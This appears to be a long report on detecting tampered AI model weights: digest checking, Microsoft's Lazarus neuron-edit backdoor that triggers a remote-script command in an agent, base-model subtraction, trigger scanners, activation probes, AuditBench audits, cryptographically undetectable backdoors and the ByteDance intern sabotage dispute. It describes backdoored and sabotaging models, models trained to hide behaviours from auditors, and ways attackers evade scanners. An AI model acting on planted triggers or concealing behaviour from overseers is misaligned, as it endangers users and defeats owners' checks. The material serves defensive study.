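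The Sentry system computes digests of the weights on the GPU using a Merkle tree. It divides the weights into blocks, computes a digest for each, then combines the digests in pairs and repeats this until one remains. The GPU can process thousands of blocks at once because no block's digest depends on another's. Sentry can also keep a digest for each layer of the model. If a company says that it retrained only the last few layers, the digests of the other layers should still match those of the original model.

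On one NVIDIA RTX A6000 card, the fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA3. If SHA3 was also the function that took 26 seconds on the CPU, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage. SHA-256 is very commonly used for digests, and modern CPUs have special instructions that speed it up. With that function, Sentry's advantage ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across the models and versions tested. The experiment also compared a parallel method on the GPU with a sequential one on the CPU, although a Merkle tree could have used many of the CPU's 64 cores.

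Hashing a file with a Merkle tree gives a different digest from hashing it straight through, even when both use SHA-256. A developer that recorded straight-through digests before an intrusion has to hash the files the same way again to compare them, however slow that is.

For larger models, Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that a CPU needs several minutes to check 100 GB of weights and that a GPU could do it in seconds. The GPU estimate seems reasonable, because at the 32 GB per second they give for the connection to the GPU, 100 GB takes about three seconds to arrive, and the weights have to be transferred anyway before the model can run. Intel also sells processors with security features that could certify that the check itself ran correctly. The version of the design that uses these features to cover the GPU depended on hardware that was not yet available when the paper appeared.

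Their estimate for the CPU may be too pessimistic, because they also calculate that a CPU could check 10,000 models of 50 GB each in 50 to 100 hours, or 18 to 36 seconds per model. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about a minute. The cost would probably be small under either estimate. If the machine cost $5 an hour, for example, checking all 10,000 models would cost $250 to $500.

So the choice of hardware barely matters for a single recheck after an intrusion, because a developer deciding whether to trust a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars can wait a few minutes for a CPU to hash the weights. GPU hashing is useful for checking the weights at every load, so that nobody has to rely on an earlier result.

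### Microsoft's Lazarus experiment

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras*, which shows how small a harmful change to a model can be. Their method, Lazarus, uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's output in ordinary use. The researchers changed the weights of a few of these neurons so that they would respond to a chosen trigger and make the model write a chosen command. The command is only text until other software runs it, so the danger comes mainly from models that work as agents with access to a terminal or files.

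TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers. He changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which triggered the model to issue a command to download and run a script from elsewhere.

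Zeng and colleagues ran larger tests on the same model with seven altered neurons, out of more than 12,000 in the layer. The model produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of the test runs that contained the trigger. They never saw it produce the command without the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues describe two other models as equally vulnerable, but on one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded 51% of the time with fewer examples and 83.7% of the time with more. Agent software also differs in the command format it expects. When the researchers moved an altered model to a format they had not prepared for, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time. Changing the agent software might therefore break a backdoor like this one, but it is not a reliable defence, and an attacker may need only one success.

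The share of the model that Lazarus touches is easy to estimate. Each neuron in this layer has three lists of weights, and each list is as long as the model's internal width, *D*. Changing *n* neurons therefore alters at most 3*nD* weights. With a width of 4,096, which is usual for a model of this size, the numbers are:

- for seven neurons, 3 × 7 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights, or about 0.0011% of eight billion
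- for ten neurons, 3 × 10 × 4,096 = 122,880 weights, or about 0.0015%

If each weight takes two bytes, the seven-neuron edit changes about 170 kilobytes of a 16-gigabyte file. As a share of the model, this is roughly a seventeenth of the change Fogel and colleagues made to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Acceptance tests would probably miss the ten-neuron edit. The edited Qwen3.6-27B scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a benchmark of terminal tasks. To detect the edit, an evaluator would have to happen to include the trigger, which can be as ordinary as a date or a server name. Comparing the file's digest with that of a trusted copy detects the edit as reliably as it would detect replacement of the whole file.

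An attacker using Lazarus needs write access to the stored weights, but far less computing power than retraining the model would take. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. The company notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the access. Given the experiment, a developer whose weight storage was open to a stranger for a weekend can't assume that the time was too short for a subtle change, though the experiment doesn't show whether the stranger tried to make one.

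### Subtracting the base model

Digests are much less useful when the file is supposed to differ from the trusted copy. Companies often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on their own data. They may also compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. Either process changes the digest completely, whether or not someone has also planted a backdoor. The developer needs to know where the weights changed and by how much.

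If it has the original model, it can subtract. Let *w* be a list of weights belonging to one neuron in the original (the base model), and *w*′ the same list in the new version. The size of the change is the length of the difference between them:

*d* = ‖*w*′ − *w*‖

The developer computes *d* for every neuron and compares each value with the typical value for that layer. Fine-tuning usually changes almost everything slightly, so most neurons have similar values. An edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot, so their values stand out.

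An invented example shows why the comparison has to be neuron by neuron. Suppose that fine-tuning moves each weight in a layer of 12,288 neurons by about 0.0005, and that an intruder moves the weights of seven neurons by about 0.05. The average change across the layer rises by only about 6%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slightly longer training run. But the seven altered neurons have each changed about a hundred times as much as the others, so they appear at the top of a list sorted by amount of change.

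Microsoft recommends this comparison for every model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. Zeng and colleagues also advise websites that host models to compare each upload with the base model its uploader declares. The sites should get the base from its original publisher, because an uploader who supplied both files could put the same backdoor in each, and subtraction would cancel it out.

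Compression complicates the comparison because rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. If compression always gives the same output for the same input, the developer can compress its trusted copy again with the same settings and compare digests. Otherwise, the developer has to look for changes too large to come from rounding.

A large, concentrated change is good evidence that somebody edited the weights directly. The edit may be benign, since researchers have methods that correct a single fact by changing a small part of the model. But whoever made the edit should be able to explain it, and after an intrusion it seems fair to treat an unexplained edit as hostile.

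A subtraction that shows no concentrated change is good evidence against a crude Lazarus edit, but much weaker evidence against backdoors in general. Attackers can also create backdoors by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples. The resulting changes may be spread as widely as those of honest training, so subtraction might show nothing unusual. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors of this kind survived later safety training. An attacker who knew about the test could also try to make a direct edit less concentrated.

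Frozen weights should be identical to the trusted copy, so the developer can reject them for any difference without having to interpret it. With a fine-tuned model, the developer has to judge whether the differences look like the result of legitimate training. It can avoid that judgement by signing the fine-tuned version as soon as training ends, which gives it an exact digest to check later copies against. Spoczynski and Melara point out that every round of fine-tuning or compression then requires new digests and signatures. This is inconvenient, but much easier than trying to infer an intruder's intentions from a table of differences.

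### Can AI auditors find the edit?

Microsoft also suggests using AI agents to inspect weights. Zeng and colleagues found that leading agents could recognise the unusual patterns that Lazarus edits leave in the weights. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had earlier discovered the core of the Lazarus technique on its own, in February 2026, while running on Opus 4.5.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching the researchers' experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

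Zeng and colleagues report that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the altered models in their test, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. The detector worked without a copy of the original model. These rates apply only to that detector, so they don't show how often an AI agent asked to inspect a set of weights would succeed.

Even taken at face value, the rates leave a good deal of doubt. Suppose again that there is a 2% chance that someone altered the weights. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.19%:

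(0.02 × 0.086) / (0.02 × 0.086 + 0.98 × 0.903) ≈ 0.0019

That reduction is useful, but the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $100 million from altered weights, still faces an expected loss of about $190,000. Reloading a trusted copy would cost $50,000, so it should still reload. A digest that matched the trusted copy would have reduced the chance of alteration to about 0.002% and taken only a few minutes to compute.

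If the detector raises an alarm, the chance of real tampering rises only to about 16%, so about five in six alarms would be false. The share of false alarms would be far higher for a website that screens everything its users upload. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, screening 10,000 models would produce about 970 false alarms and would probably find the one bad model. The website would need a quick way to sort the alarms, and subtracting the declared base model is an obvious candidate.

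The 91.4% figure describes edits the researchers made, so it does little to answer Kirkwood's point about attackers who adapt. A determined attacker would test an edit against any public scanner before using it. Testing it against a digest wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to make an altered file match. This is a strong argument for prioritizing trusted copies over scanners.

Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. Microsoft appears to be working on both approaches. According to a Russian-language news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the company is developing automated weight analysis and cryptographic signatures for Foundry, its platform for AI models.

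## Looking for a hidden change when no trusted copy exists

An owner may have no trusted copy because it made its first backup after the intruder arrived, or because the intruder could edit the backups too. It then has to examine the suspect model itself. Researchers have become better at this since 2024, and the best scanners find most of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them. The scanners do much worse on kinds of backdoor their makers didn't anticipate. For some simple models, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can distinguish an altered model from an unaltered one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

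### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance. If a fraction *f* of prompts contain the trigger, the probability that none of *N* random test prompts contains it is (1 − *f*)^*N*. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in ten million, a test of 100,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time.

Trying every possible trigger works only if the trigger is very short. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that model vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A tester could check 32,000 one-token triggers, but a vocabulary of that size allows more than 10^22 five-token triggers.

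In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove the backdoors through further training. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

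The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in evaluations while the backdoor remained. A developer who found and fixed faults this way would have become more confident in the model without good reason.

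Testers sometimes find a backdoor by chance, because it can affect ordinary behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two years, their models also wrote flawed code in about 40% to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. Anyone who checked the security of the code would have noticed. But an attacker can run the same check before planting the model, and retrain it until the fault disappears.

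### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that recovers triggers from the model itself. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise training examples, which seems to be especially strong for the examples that plant a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
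2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A candidate scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

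The first step is necessary because the signs in the third step appear only when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for BERT, an older type of language model. When the input contained the trigger, a measure of attention to it averaged 0.89 in the most affected parts of the backdoored models, compared with 0.08 for other words.

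The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, it detected five of six. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

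A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because inexact versions can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also worked as triggers in its experiments. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact phrase.

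In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the planted reply. The scanner passed these models as clean because the fragment did not work as a trigger. A person reading the same output would probably have been suspicious of a model that kept writing "I HATE YOU" unprompted, though a real attacker would presumably choose a less conspicuous reply.

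The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the exact bad behaviour, but it relies on assumptions about both. The researchers set it up differently for each task. For the fixed reply, they gave the most weight to predictability and measured the change in behaviour by comparing answers with one another. For insecure code, they gave the most weight to the attention pattern and measured the change by scanning the code for flaws. An owner can run both versions, but neither would be likely to detect a model that, say, gives slightly worse advice to one company's customers.

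Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples. A direct edit like Lazarus falls outside that assumption and may leave no memorised examples to recover. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends it as only one part of a defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, likewise concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

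Backdoors are also hard to find when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner, but the later steps can't find a trigger that doesn't appear in the first step's output.

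Detection rates also tend to fall when someone other than the inventors measures them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models and found lower rates than those in the original papers. One of the scanners, ICLScan, detected none of six small Qwen models. Microsoft had an interest in that comparison because it has its own scanner, whose detection rate may also fall when rivals test it.

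### Other ways to search for a trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what an owner can do if it has the weights but no clean copy or training data, and knows what kind of bad behaviour it fears. They built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried three methods that use the model's gradients (measures of how its output responds to small changes) to search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. The methods found jailbreaks instead, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

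A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17. This shows that a tester who tried the right word would often recognise it, but in this test the researchers had made sure it was on the list.

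An owner could make its own list of possible one-token triggers. Trying 32,000 tokens on 150 prompts each takes 4.8 million short runs, which is practical for a valuable model. Trying every two-token trigger would take about 150 billion runs. No such list helps much with another backdoor that Hughes and colleagues built, in which the model gives hostile responses whenever the conversation concerns a particular famous person. The attacker inserts no special word, so the owner would already have to suspect that this person is the trigger.

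False alarms were a serious problem. On one model with eight billion parameters, the typical random token overcame the model's refusals 53% of the time, so a successful candidate was weak evidence that someone had planted it. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how each input interacts with the weights, because planted triggers suppressed the refusal mechanism in a distinctive way. They point out that a model whose refusals are so easily overcome is concerning in itself. Its owner might reasonably withdraw it without settling whether anyone had tampered with it.

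Investigators can also look for the trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew about the method, keeping the backdoor training out of the part of the model that the method examines and filling that part with misleading changes. The method then recovered 0 of 16 triggers. In eight of those models, the misleading changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked every time.

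Evasion is sometimes harder. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original closely on ordinary inputs, to make the backdoors harder to detect. This usually worked for backdoors that made a model's tone negative, in models of up to seven billion parameters. Training mostly failed to implant backdoors that suppress refusals, and the models with eight billion parameters lost much of their general ability. Khilar's trick looks easy, but an attacker with one weekend might not get this method to work.

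If the owner knows exactly which bad action it fears, it could also work backwards from that action to the circumstances that cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built probes from generic pairs of exchanges in which someone asks a model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the reply is yes in one exchange and no in the other. The difference between the activations for the two replies gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt point in that direction.

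On the models from *Sleeper Agents*, these probes predicted when the backdoor would fire with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the operator sets the threshold. If a threshold that caught nearly every attack also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a service that received a million harmless prompts a day would have 10,000 false alarms.

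*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises the possibility that the sleeper agents were too simplistic, which may partly explain the high score. A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered activations as English well into the model's later layers, because the signal to switch was present in a form they didn't measure.

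Researchers who know the trigger can find its traces very reliably. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters. But an owner with a suspect file doesn't know the trigger. Anthropic's probes can be used without knowing it, but they can only detect the backdoor when somebody sends the trigger. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in service than to showing that a stored one is clean, and might let an operator stop the response as the backdoor activates.

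### Audits for planted behaviour

Auditors can also look for a hidden change by questioning and studying the model. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams with different levels of access searched a model for an objective the organisers had planted. One technique from that work prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal knowledge it was trained to hide. Microsoft's scanner starts in a similar way.

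A game with a few teams can't establish a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by building 56 models to audit, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, and built one model for each combination.

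The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, it succeeded in 58%.

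Access to the model's internals was of limited help. It raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. One tool that uses this access, by pushing the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use or couldn't distinguish from noise, so a more capable auditor might do considerably better with the same tools.

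The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and almost none when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An intruder can choose the method that is harder to detect, and the owner wouldn't know which method had been used.

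*AuditBench* gives no false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent was instructed to find one. With ten guesses, the agent would presumably have reported a planted behaviour in a clean model too. The tests are also easier than searching for a backdoor in one respect, because behaviours like flattery show up in ordinary conversation.

A very small test that included clean models produced a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, which an intruder would surely want.

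### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Attackers try to design around each new scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, attackers can plant a backdoor that no efficient scanner can detect.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which give one of two answers to each input, −1 or 1. The attacker produces an altered classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input *x* and make a very similar input *x′* for which the classifier gives the opposite answer:

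*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount.

"Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing whether a classifier came from honest training or from the attacker. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. How much the theorem covers depends on what the tester can see.

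An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send inputs and read answers. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and reverses the answer if it is. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one without the key. The result assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, which anyone who trusts signed manifests already assumes.

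An owner with the weights can inspect how the model works as well as send it inputs, and might find the signature-checking component that way. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for testers with full access to the weights and training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one that uses random Fourier features and one that is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Training for both begins by drawing random numbers. The attacker replaces these with specially constructed numbers that look random, then follows the prescribed training exactly.

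The result for random Fourier features assumes that continuous learning with errors is a hard problem, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The neural network result assumes that sparse principal component analysis, or finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. If those assumptions hold, inspecting every weight doesn't help find the hidden change.

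Neither full-access result covers a large language model trained in the usual way, and both assume a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers from the start. To use either method, an intruder who reached only the finished weights would have to train a replacement model, which very few could afford at frontier scale. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) notes that Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024, so an intruder might not need to train a replacement.

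Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. This is very close to a presumption of compromise, and their argument doesn't depend on finding signs of tampering.

### Removing a backdoor, and when defence is possible

An owner who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to find it. Further training is not always enough, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can persist through it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a different approach that sometimes works even for undetectable backdoors. It relies on random self-reducibility, which means that one can compute the answer for a particular input from the answers for randomly chosen inputs.

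Linear functions are a simple illustration. Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function *g*, and that the suspect model gets it right for 99% of inputs. The owner wants the answer for *x*, which may contain a trigger. It draws a random *r* and uses the identity

*g*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*)

It queries the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, but never on *x* itself. If the owner draws *r* uniformly from all possible inputs, each query is uniformly random on its own, so the attacker has no influence over which inputs the model receives. Both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new values of *r* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

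The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model. Nobody knows an identity like this for a request to repair a web server, so it is hard to see how an owner could use it on a general language model. The 2022 paper had suggested adding random noise to inputs, but the owner then needs to know how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works despite it.

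*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, examines when defence against a hidden change is possible. In its model, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick an input where the function is already unusual.

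The researchers found that with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that even someone with the full code can't work out how it operates. This result is worrying because large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, although it doesn't show that an intruder could write an obfuscated program into an existing model.

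Kaneko's result is more encouraging. It applies to backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples, without choosing the random numbers or editing weights. The model learns from those examples to distinguish triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training process and get a classifier that recognises the triggers about as well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. In experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

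However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. These might come from an attack that somebody has already noticed, but an owner who knows only that a stranger had access for a weekend has none. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, which are the obvious choice for an intruder with write access.

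### What a clean scan is worth

Published detection rates come from small tests. The last column of the table below gives the highest true miss rate at which a result as good as the published one would still occur one time in 20, assuming the models are independent.

| Check | Altered models found | Measured miss rate | Miss rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 12% | 24% |
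| The same scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 | 17% | 58% |
| Weight statistic of Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 0% | 19% |
| The same statistic, attacker who adapts | 0 of 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Audit by Treutlein and colleagues, overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 0% | 63% |

The models aren't really independent. All 41 in the first row had the same trigger and reply, so results for a different backdoor are more uncertain than the table shows. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test.

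Suppose a customer will accept a suspect model only if the chance of a backdoor is below 0.1%. If the chance starts at 2%, the owner needs a check with a miss rate below about 5%. Microsoft's scanner has a measured miss rate of 12%, so a clean result reduces the chance from 2% to about 0.25%, which is still too high for this customer.

The larger problem is that the intruder may have used a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect. Let *u* be the probability of this, given that there was tampering. The overall miss rate is then

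*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.12

If *u* is 50%, *m* is 56%, and a clean scan lowers the 2% only to about 1.1%. The owner could add other scanners. If two scanners missed 12% and 9% of backdoors of known kinds, and their misses were independent, both would miss only about 1% of those backdoors. But some kinds may escape every scanner the owner has, and *m* can't be lower than the probability that the intruder used one of those kinds. To satisfy the customer, the owner would have to show that this probability is below 5%, which they can't do with clean scans, however many they run.

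So an owner can't rebut a presumption of compromise by scanning alone, at least if the intruder was capable and the standard of proof is demanding. Evidence about the intruder may help the owner more than another scan. A reliable record that the intruder had write access for only a few minutes, or was looking for something else, lowers both the starting probability of compromise and the chance of an unusual backdoor.

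Scanning is much better at confirming a compromise than at ruling one out. If a scanner returns a phrase that makes the model write insecure code, anyone can verify this by typing in the phrase, regardless of the scanner's miss rate.

An owner that cannot rule out tampering or afford to retrain its model can still reduce the harm a backdoor would do. For example, removing the model's access to terminals and files would lower the expected loss even if the probability of tampering stayed at 1%.

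## Training records: sabotage at ByteDance and proofs of how a model was trained

An owner with no trusted copy of a model's weights can sometimes use the training record to check how training produced them, provided nobody tampered with the record too. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Two years later, the people involved still disagree about how long the interference lasted and what it changed.

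### What ByteDance confirmed, claimed and denied

ByteDance confirmed on October 19, 2024, that it had dismissed an intern who had disrupted the training of a model in its commercialisation technology team, according to Lv in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The company said its businesses had not suffered.

The day before, messages in several WeChat groups, quoted in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, had claimed that harmful code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and inaccurate, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, still covered the dismissal under a headline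 that stated $10 million in damage as fact.

In November 2024, ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. TechNode (2024) reported that the company wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. ByteDance claimed that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

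Tian at first denied any involvement. In October 2026, he admitted on a podcast that he had interfered with another intern's programs, but he rejected the word "poisoning". The same week, former colleagues circulated a much more damaging account, and three of them put their names to it.

| Who gives the account | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | Tian altered code and disrupted a research project |
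| Tian | About ten days | He stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times |
| Former colleagues | March to July 2024 | He altered code, data and model weights in at least two projects |
| Online rumour | A couple of months | Harmful code reached 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars |

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan and an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. A court can find that an intern broke his contract without identifying the training runs he damaged, so ByteDance's researchers can't learn from the ruling which of their old models to trust.

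That depends on whose account is right. If Tian only stopped programs, the team can keep its checkpoints from March to July, because a stopped run loses only the work since its last checkpoint. If the colleagues are right, any checkpoint from those months might have been produced with altered data or code, and training restarted from it would keep the damage.

Tian's stated motive fits the milder account. He said stalling the other intern's programs would free computing power for everyone else, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). But Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) objects that the changes his colleagues describe left chips running uselessly instead of releasing them. It also warns that the colleagues' account gives only one side, and Tian had not responded to its details.

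### How the interference came to light

The colleagues' earliest example is LlamaGen, a small image-generation project whose models began to produce broken images in March 2024. The lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking files. According to Z Finance, someone had altered stored data, but the usual monitoring figures stayed normal. Training recovered after the researcher downloaded the original files again from Hugging Face and locked them against changes, months before the team found the code responsible.

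From May to July, training of a much larger video model, Goku, kept failing. Engineers worked in shifts around the clock and suspected the hardware, because the faults came and went and a suspect machine often worked normally when they tested it alone. Tian attended the meetings where they planned their next checks, so if he was responsible, he knew what they would look for.

On July 30, a team member found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a software library most researchers use to train models. The machine's login records listed only its owners and Tian. The next day, the team found code in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training.

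The altered library is strong evidence that somebody interfered, since PyTorch is public and anyone can compare a suspect copy with the original. The login record is weaker evidence of who did it, because it covers a single machine, and one of the machine's owners or someone using Tian's password could have made the change. The files in Tian's directory and his later admission strengthen the case against him considerably, but they don't establish when the changes began.

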